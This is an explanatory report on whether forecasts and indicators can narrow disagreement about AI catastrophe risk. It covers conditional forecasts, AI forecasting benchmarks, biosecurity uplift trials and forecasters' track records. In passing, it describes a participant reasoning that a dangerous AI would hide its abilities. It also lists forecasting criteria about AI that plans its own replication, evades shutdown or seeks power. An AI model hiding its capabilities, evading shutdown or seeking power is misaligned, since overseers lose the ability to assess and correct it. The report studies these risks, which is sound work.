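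On these figures, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink by about 5%, or 1.2 points, to 21.5 points. They calculated the 5% as the expected fall in their logarithmic measure of disagreement, then applied it to the gap in percentage points. A plain average of the two outcomes gives 21.7 points, a fall of about one point. On either calculation, the best shared indicator in the study would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement.

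Nearly all of the convergence would come from evaluators not finding these abilities, because the concerned group would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress passed without them. If evaluators did find them, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% according to the main results, but to only 0.25% according to an appendix. Two sceptics would raise their estimates to 5%, including Kim, who started at 0.02% and called a self-copying AI virus "an incredibly scary thing".

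The concerned group didn't agree about this finding either. Five would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points. Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass such a test would also be clever enough to hide its abilities, so one that showed them openly was probably on our side. Others thought a positive result would at least show that the tests worked, or would push governments to act. The effect therefore varied widely between pairs. The question would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint and Riley, but a few pairs would end up further apart.

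### The same disaster, two answers

The concerned group gave contradictory answers about whether "escalating warning shots", two AI-caused disasters of increasing size, would indicate a higher or lower risk of catastrophe. In the quick version of the question, the group's median estimate of that risk was 37% with the disasters and about 23% without them. In the longer version, it was 17% with them and again about 23% without.

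Both versions used the same thresholds. By 2030, AI had to cause an event that killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage within three days. Within three years of that, it had to cause a second event that killed at least 100,000 people or did $10 billion of damage. The longer version specified that the harm had to come from AI acting autonomously, or be something that would have been impossible without major advances in AI. Drones in Ukraine therefore wouldn't count, but a terrorist who used AI to build a much deadlier bioweapon would. The longer version also excluded falls in share prices from the damage, and required more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers to agree that AI developments since 2022 had made the difference.

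These clarifications could have changed the answers in either direction. Excluding ordinary uses of AI leaves events that are more alarming, which should raise the estimate. But the terrorist example may have led people to think about human misuse, which is weaker evidence than a rogue system would be about whether people are losing control of AI. According to the clarifications, the question was meant to capture "warning shots", a phrase that could lead people to think about who would be warned.

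Participants also had about an hour instead of ten minutes. Most people probably think of the disaster itself first, and may take longer to consider what would happen afterwards. An attack that killed 100,000 people would give governments a strong reason to restrict AI, and most of humanity would still be alive to respond. Some of the concerned group had just lowered their estimates after much milder events because public figures and regulators were paying attention. Blake, from the other side, also thought a limited warning shot might reduce the risk if it caused enough alarm.

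A disaster might also lower someone's estimate of the risk without making the world any safer. The most feared scenario is one with no warning. Someone who had expected that might take a disaster as evidence that AI failures will become visible in stages, giving people chances to learn from them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for the risk given that the event happened, so the answers combine the effects of a disaster with the evidence it would provide.

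Chance could explain part of the difference, since a few changed answers can shift such a small group's median a lot. In the longer version, one concerned participant put the risk after the disasters at 90% and another put it at 6%. The median of 17% doesn't show that the group disagreed completely about whether such a warning would be good or bad news. The sceptics were more consistent about the direction. The disasters would raise their median to 0.32% in the quick version and 1.3% in the longer one.

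### Asking experts for better questions

In a separate study published in August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to look for better indicators. They asked which plausible events would significantly change the interviewees' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. They used the answers to write 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters then rated how informative the questions were.

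McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored as more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 40. Among questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but it wasn't statistically significant.

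The highest score, 6.3% of an oracle's, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and people failing to respond effectively. A question about AI systems taking away people's basic freedoms by 2030 came next, at 3.6%. It would resolve yes if, for example, AI froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year or stopped 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Questions about revenue from deep learning (the technique behind modern AI), an AI system that seeks power, and pathogens capable of causing extinction scored between 1.4% and 1.7%. The best of the popular questions, on whether a project to align superintelligent AI would succeed, scored 0.28%.

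The ninefold advantage over the popular questions is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody designed those ten questions to be informative about extinction. People on forecasting platforms choose what to forecast, and most choose events that interest them for their own sake. The scores are also averages over eight people, so one unusually strong reaction can raise them considerably, and they aren't directly comparable with the medians from the 2023 study. The top question won't resolve until 2050, which is too late to help narrow the dispute soon.

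The study supports one finding from the adversarial collaboration. Superforecasters again preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about alignment and advanced capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because the groups were small. All their experts were worried about AI and all their superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the difference came from people's training or from their views about the risk. They also found that popular platforms had few questions on what the experts cared about. Only 7% of the platforms' AI questions were about harm from AI, compared with 20% of the questions from the interviews.

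### Why no indicator closed the gap

Some of the low scores came from poor questions. Both sides thought instrumental convergence was important, but a question about four published examples of it had no value for the median person in either group. Ume said that such examples would be easy to produce, and Wesley said that everything depended on who judged them. The interview study shows that more careful work can produce better questions, but even the best of these would remove less than a tenth of the average rater's uncertainty. In the 2023 study, half of the concerned group had no question worth more than about 5% as much to them as an oracle's answer.

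The short horizon probably explains more. Seven years of evidence is a limited guide to the following seventy, and the sceptics expected trouble much later than that. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or AI making life miserable in most countries. The groups gave similar probabilities for these outcomes over a thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, but expected them at very different times.

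| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because the median of each answer was taken separately.)

Both groups were about 90% confident that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about when it would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Several sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, as happened with self-driving cars, and they gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 without being widely used. Someone who expects the danger in the 2300s has little reason to change their mind if 2030 passes without serious harm from AI.

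The similarity of the 40% and 30% figures is only limited evidence that the two sides agree. The wider set of outcomes includes a surveillance state that people build with AI, which the sceptics thought slightly more likely this century than the concerned group did. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%. Also, nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and people who have no idea may choose a middling number.

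Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the groups differ in worldview, since the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This fits with how each side trusted its own experts and largely ignored the other's. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected that this preference for theoretical arguments counts as a worldview only if the concerned group reason the same way about other subjects, and might otherwise be special pleading for a favourite idea. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to offer a theory of why it will happen.

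A third reader accepted that explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader wrote that if such an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, that is strong evidence against it. The evidence would be stronger if the organisers had picked superforecasters at random, because the people they invited had already spent months in a tournament on existential risk and still put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%.

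## Can conditional forecasts be trusted?

The 2023 study scored every indicator from people's answers about what the risk would be if a given event happened. The scores mean little if people answer a different question from the one they were asked, or if they don't change their minds as they said they would when the event happens. Researchers now have some evidence on both problems, and the most complete case comes from forecasts of biological risk.

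### "If" and "because"

Asking how likely B is if A happens means asking what A would be evidence for, which is different from asking whether A would cause B. A can be evidence that B will happen even if A itself makes B less likely.

Suppose forecasters estimate the chance of a major AI disaster by 2035 if the US Congress passes a strict AI law by 2028. Congress is more likely to pass such a law after something alarming has happened, so news of the law is partly news of the alarm. These invented figures show the effect:

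| By 2028 | Chance | Chance that Congress passes the law | Disaster risk with the law | Disaster risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming AI incident | 20% | 70% | 5% | 10% |
| No such incident | 80% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The law halves the risk in both rows. But 64% of the worlds with the law have also had an incident, compared with 8% of the worlds without it. The correct conditional forecasts are therefore:

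risk if the law passes = 0.64 × 5% + 0.36 × 1% = 3.5%

risk if it doesn't = 0.08 × 10% + 0.92 × 2% = 2.6%

To find the law's effect on the risk, we have to keep the chance of an incident at 20% in both cases, which gives 1.8% with the law and 3.6% without it. Comparing the earlier figures directly would wrongly suggest that the law raises the risk by about a third.

Both pairs of figures are correct. Anyone using the law as an indicator needs 3.5% and 2.6%, the estimates a person should hold after hearing the news. A member of Congress deciding how to vote needs 1.8% and 3.6%. Errors arise when people give one kind of estimate and researchers treat it as the other. Some of the concerned participants in 2023 may have mixed the two when answering the "warning shots" question.

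### Markets, lotteries and longer lists of questions

A conditional prediction market has the same flaw. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens, and the organisers cancel every trade if the law doesn't pass. Traders therefore win or lose money only if the law passes. The disaster has a 3.5% chance in that case, so the price should settle near 3.5 cents. A trader who correctly worked out the law's effect and therefore sold at 1.8 cents would lose money on average.

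Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses an election as an example. A bad economy may bring the opposition to power and then persist, so the economy may well do worse if the opposition wins, even if its policies help. A market can't correct for this because it can pay out only on observable events, and nobody can observe the same year under the other party.

Deciding by coin toss whether the law passed would solve the problem, because its passage would no longer be a sign of anything else. Traders would then price the disaster at 1.8 cents with the law and 3.6 cents without it. No legislature will decide a national AI law this way, but a regulator could choose by lottery which AI products get an extra audit. That would show how audits affect products, but not how a national law affects competition between companies. A government could also decide one bill in a hundred by lottery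 and cancel bets on the rest, but traders would then get their money back 99 times out of 100 and have little reason to bet.

The other approach is to ask more questions. If a forecaster fills in every cell of the table above, we can calculate the law's effect. Alexander reports that forecasting experts regard a causal forecast as essentially a combination of conditional ones. A long list of variables produces far too many combinations for a person to forecast, but an AI model can forecast them cheaply. At least one company is already trying something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

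The method depends on having the right list. If Congress acts on a secret intelligence report that the forecaster has left out, the bias remains. A longer list can also be worse. If the list includes how fast AI progresses after the law passes, the forecaster will compare only worlds with equal progress and miss any safety the law achieves by slowing AI down.

These problems will matter more if governments act on conditional forecasts directly. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that AI evaluators with access to every leading company's code and research notes should forecast the risk of dangers such as a biological disaster if a company deploys its model. High forecasts would trigger regulation. But companies are more likely to deploy models they have found to be safe. A forecast that assumes deployment would partly reflect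 that caution, so it could understate the danger of deploying a model the company had doubts about.

### What experts and AI models forecast in 2026

The expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026 gave the most detailed conditional forecasts from human forecasters. The panel considered a slow-progress scenario for 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The catastrophe is again the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

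| Chance of an AI catastrophe (median expert) | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Based on the figures for 2100, learning that the world was on the rapid path rather than the slow one would have a likelihood ratio of about 5.4, compared with 3 for the hypothetical blackout, and people would know by the end of 2030. But many possible outcomes lie between the two paths, and these would be weaker evidence.

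The Forecasting Research Institute says the gap between the columns partly identifies the "additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress", which is a causal claim. The experts' written reasons give it some support, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But rapid progress would also be a sign of other things that are dangerous in themselves, such as a race between companies or countries under weak rules. A policy that slowed AI without calming the race might then reduce the risk by much less than a factor of five. The gap could also understate the effect of rapid progress. If a frightening incident led governments to halt development, progress would be slow in a world that had just turned out to be dangerous.

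The panel's forecasts of cybercrime will be easier to check. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion by 2031 on the slow path, and $31 billion and $70 billion on the rapid one. Comparing these forecasts with reported losses can show within a few years whether the panel's conditional forecasts are accurate, at least for ordinary crime.

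The panel gave an unconditional 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven event by 2050, one that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%. The timing forecast is conditional: experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event will happen by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. Quoting the one-in-four figure without its condition would therefore overstate the near-term risk by more than half.

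Since September 2026, AI models have produced similar forecasts every week for the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Four leading models each search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short explanation. On 10 September, the median probability they gave for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The institute reports that the four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, while the human experts' median was 2%.

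The models also forecast how capable the best AI would be six months later, on an index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many benchmarks. Each model then forecast the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if the score reached the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. This condition raised the forecast chance of catastrophe 1.42-fold, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The experts' estimate for 2030 was more than twelve times as high on the rapid path as on the slow one, but those paths describe two very different worlds, while the models' condition covers only one half-year of unusually fast progress. The dashboard's condition has the advantage that it can be checked on 10 March 2027.

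### Replaying a strategy game

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions. Conditional questions seem to be harder. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse when the institute tested them on these questions about a year ago, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the idea of a condition. The experts he spoke to in November expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters.

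Conditional forecasts are difficult to score. If a forecaster says that B has a 30% chance given A, and A happens once, B either follows or doesn't, so one outcome can't show whether 30% was right. In 2017 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, proposed using simulated worlds that researchers could run repeatedly. Forecasters would read reports of computer-played games of *Civilization*, in which rival societies expand, trade and fight. The institute's researchers are now doing this with Freeciv, a free version of the game.

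Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published the first full results in November, in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran eight games, each with five computer-controlled civilisations, and saved them at turn 60. They then continued each saved game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city falls in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, its true probability of falling is 30%. If war breaks out in 400, and the city falls in 240 of those, its true probability of falling given war is 60%.

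Lee and colleagues gave 24 AI models a written report of the game at turn 60 and asked for forecasts, then revealed one true fact about what happened next and asked again. When the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they sometimes moved them too far and sometimes not far enough, so on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the first ones. The first forecasts were an even larger problem. Every model did worse than a simple rule that ignored the fact and based its forecasts on how often the same kind of event happened in the other games.

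These questions were about evidence, but Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same game in *CivWorldBench* to ask about causes. They loaded a saved game, changed one thing, such as the money in a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and compared the result with an unchanged copy. They also made placebo changes that should have had almost no effect. Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of a real change's effect better than chance. Nearly all did worse at predicting its size than someone who always answered "no effect", because their predictions shifted about as much for the placebos as for the real changes. GLM-5.3 was the best model at forecasting ordinary quantities in the game, but it was worse than several others at predicting the direction in which a change would move them.

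The models did better when they could draw on a well-understood mechanism. Lee and colleagues also described simulated epidemics to the models and asked how many people would catch the disease if a given share of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Epidemiologists have had equations for this kind of problem for a century, but no similar equations exist for the effects of AI laws.

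The games may also understate what AI forecasters can do. Lee and colleagues ran the models on their lowest reasoning settings where they could, and gave them a summary of the game rather than its full state. Nobody knows how closely skill at forecasting Freeciv games matches skill at forecasting the real world. Still, the results suggest that the direction of the dashboard's 1.42 is more reliable than its exact size.

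The models' 75th percentiles may also be too low. In the longest Freeciv forecasts, outcomes exceeded them 56% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25% of the time. In forecasts of real US measles records made 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded them 82% of the time. If the models also underestimate AI progress, as forecasters often have, the dashboard's "fast" case is closer to what people should expect anyway.

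### What biologists said would worry them

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The respondents also considered 13 capabilities that AI might develop. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI could do that in early 2026.

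Someone whose forecast is 0.3%, and would rise to 1.5% if a condition were met, can consistently give that condition at most a 20% chance. These experts could easily stay within that limit, since most thought that AI would reach such abilities between 2030 and 2040. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

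By their own account, the experts should have raised their estimates fivefold. The institute didn't publish a second round with the same people, but it soon surveyed a different group about nearly the same event. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median for 2028 was 0.3%, the same figure the earlier group gave before anyone knew about o3's result.

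The comparison is imperfect because the second group may have been less worried to begin with, and some of its members may not have heard about o3. A difference in wording can't explain the low figure, because the second survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimate. Some in the second group may also have expected safeguards to lower the risk. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also blocked misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers.

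It also seems likely that experts who expected AI to match top virologists in the 2030s were imagining everything else AI would be able to do by then. AI passed the test years earlier than they expected, without those other abilities. The forecast of 1.5% may have been sensible for the world the experts had in mind but a poor guide to the world in which the condition came true.

### What the trial found

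A more direct test was already under way. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks representing some of the skills needed to build a virus. A random half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safeguards off. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

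| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that those percentages represent five people out of 76 and four out of 77. With so few successes, the trial is weak evidence about how many times more likely success is with AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further through the steps of all five.

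The trial was much more informative about how often novices with AI succeed at all. If the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 of the 77 would have succeeded. Four did, which is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, it started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%.

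Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what risk they would estimate if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. By that scale, forecasters who had expected 27% and saw 5% should have cut their estimates by more than half. The median fell by only a third, so they moved in the direction they had indicated, but perhaps not as far. This check is rough, because the scale applies to a later trial and forecasters who expected 27% had presumably allowed for some chance of a much lower figure.

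The two surveys gave surprisingly similar forecasts of the risk if novices had the skill, although they asked different people differently worded questions. The forecast was 1.3% in the later survey if half of the novices in a trial succeeded, and 1.25% in the earlier one if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. However, the fivefold rise in risk that the earlier experts forecast for a test score did not recur in the later survey.

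The forecasts of outbreak risk also converged. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and in the second the range was notably narrower. The adversarial collaboration had hoped for this result but did not get it. But the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's result, so some of them may just have moved towards the other forecasts. A comparison group that saw only the other forecasts would have shown how much the evidence contributed.

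### Test scores compared with trials

The virology test and the trial gave opposite impressions of AI models from the same few months. Random assignment doesn't explain the difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and on its computer-based tasks those with AI did much better and sometimes beat experts. The difference was between answering questions on a screen, as in the virology test, and doing the work by hand, as in the trial.

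Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Four in ten of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, trust in AI fell in the group that had it and grew in the other group.

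One of the trial's senior authors argued in a post for METR (2026) that biology benchmarks used to be good at ruling out danger, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to turn a novice into one. Now that models outscore experts, the same tests can no longer do that. As an invented example, suppose a model that would help novices has a 95% chance of outscoring experts, and a model that wouldn't has a 60% chance. If a model doesn't outscore experts, the odds that it wouldn't help novices are multiplied by eight. If it does, the odds that it would help them are multiplied by only about 1.6. Anyone who chooses a benchmark as an indicator should therefore ask for forecasts conditional on both a pass and a fail, because one result can be much stronger evidence than the other.

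Trials have their own weaknesses. This one cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading benchmark, but it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It covered only novices, and trials of AI's help to expert teams would probably be much harder to run, according to the post. The trial may have underestimated how much AI helps, if people outside the laboratory have longer to learn how to use it. It may also have overestimated what novices could do alone, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 that later trials can be compared with.

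A trial also measures only the first step towards a disaster. A randomised trial can show that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, but the forecasters thought that even this result would only slightly more than double the risk of an outbreak. No trial can check that judgement. Most of them don't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters have recorded what they would believe after each result, so a repeat would test them as well as the models.

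## Does being right about the near term show who is right about the long term?

Forecasters' past predictions are also evidence. If one side of the argument about AI risk keeps predicting the next few years correctly, it seems reasonable to trust that side more about 2100. Enough forecasts have now resolved to test this idea.

### The 2022 tournament, three years on

Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, which is small and could easily be due to chance.

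The groups did differ by subject. Both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
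| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

If we treat the two columns as rival theories, each row favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. The rows aren't independent, because all four depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, so anyone who misjudged that was wrong on all four. The true likelihood ratio is probably much closer to that of a single row than to the product of all four, which is about 65 and would leave someone who began undecided between the groups more than 98% sure of the experts.

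The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

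Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions partly reflects a tendency to expect more of the same, so it is weak evidence that someone can judge whether AI will do something without precedent.

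The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their long-run estimates and found correlations that were all close to zero. If the accurate forecasters had been noticeably more or less worried than the rest, everyone else would have had a reason to move towards them. A weak relationship could still exist, since 38 questions are not many, but so far accuracy does not help us choose between 3% and 0.38%.

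### Who saw the recent pace coming

In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most were early in their careers and few were sceptics. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought such machines had more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction.

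The forecasters were good at predicting test scores, according to a review by Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. They were worse at predicting events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

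Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. This makes sense because someone can expect test scores to climb quickly and still doubt that they mean much. Epoch AI describes this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that human-level machines are decades away. A year of benchmark results can't settle which of them is right.

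In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared more kinds of forecaster over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers underestimated progress somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

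The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that a year later the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

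Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he rates his own forecasts as too slow (he had given the Millennium problem a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027), and he notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

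Some people did expect faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI taking over all programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. In July they revised the figure to about 75%.

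### Should a good record carry over?

Forecasting skill carries over to some extent. Superforecasters earned that name by forecasting well on many unrelated subjects, and habits such as checking how often similar things have happened should help with any subject. A forecasting record can also support or weaken a particular argument. Several sceptics in the 2023 follow-up thought extinction by 2100 was unlikely because human-level AI would be much harder to build than experts supposed. Anyone whose low estimate rests mainly on that argument should be less confident now.

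It is much less clear how far ahead forecasting skill extends. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most of the evidence comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of up to two years, and in one large comparison the average question stayed open for 214 days. In some evidence on 25-year forecasts, experts beat simple extrapolation on certain kinds of question, but they were much less accurate than on two-year forecasts. Nobody has a track record on 75-year questions about an event that has never happened.

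A forecasting record also can't show which of two people is more reliable if they made the same forecasts. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about short-range developments in AI, but their estimates of the probability of extinction differed eightfold. On the short-range questions where they agreed, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 whatever happens.

Forecasting how fast AI will progress is also different from forecasting how dangerous it will be. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Although the superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress, 69.8% of them expect AI to be good for the United States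 over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Leaders of AI companies have perhaps the best record on speed, but few people would adopt their views on safety for that reason.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them on technical questions rather than political ones, because on technical questions they could extend a trend line and take the result seriously. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and then turn into agents, and got the size of the largest training run in 2024 about right. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines, and AI persuasion that shifted people's political views, but he now says he was mostly wrong about these. *AI 2027* had China centralising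 its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

Two documents by overlapping authors are a small sample, but the AI Digest survey shows a similar pattern, in which participants forecast test scores well and public concern poorly. This matters because many estimates of the danger depend on what governments do. In 2023 the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 18% if the US adopted at least five of a list of twelve AI policies by the end of 2030, and at about 28% if it didn't. The equivalent figures for AI solving a famous mathematics problem were 20% and about 24%. Someone who predicts technical trends well and politics badly could therefore misjudge the risk by a wide margin. By the same reasoning, superforecasters, whose record is mostly in geopolitics, may deserve more trust about how governments will respond than about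 how good the next model will be.

### The 2023 cruxes in December 2026

The indicators from the 2023 follow-up are a more direct test, because participants said beforehand how likely each event was and how they would interpret it. Nearly half the time between the follow-up and the end of 2030 has passed. In the table, "not met" means that no publicly known event qualifies yet.

| Criterion, by 2030 | Concerned / sceptics, 2023 | Status |
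|---|---|---|
| AI supplies the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium problem | 10% / 20% | Met |
| AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | Arguable |
| Experts judge that one of the top four AI labs is in a non-democracy | 10% / 20% | Arguable |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy its own AI system, which cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | Arguable |
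| METR or a similar group finds that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | Not met |
| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | Not met |
| Half of the ten costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a breach kills or injures 100 people | 20% / 10% | Not met |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | Not met |
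| Enforced international agreements halt AI research for at least six months | 5% / 3% | Not met |
| A body that includes the US and China, with a budget of $20 million, verifies AI standards | 25% / 15% | Not met |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% / 5% | Not met |
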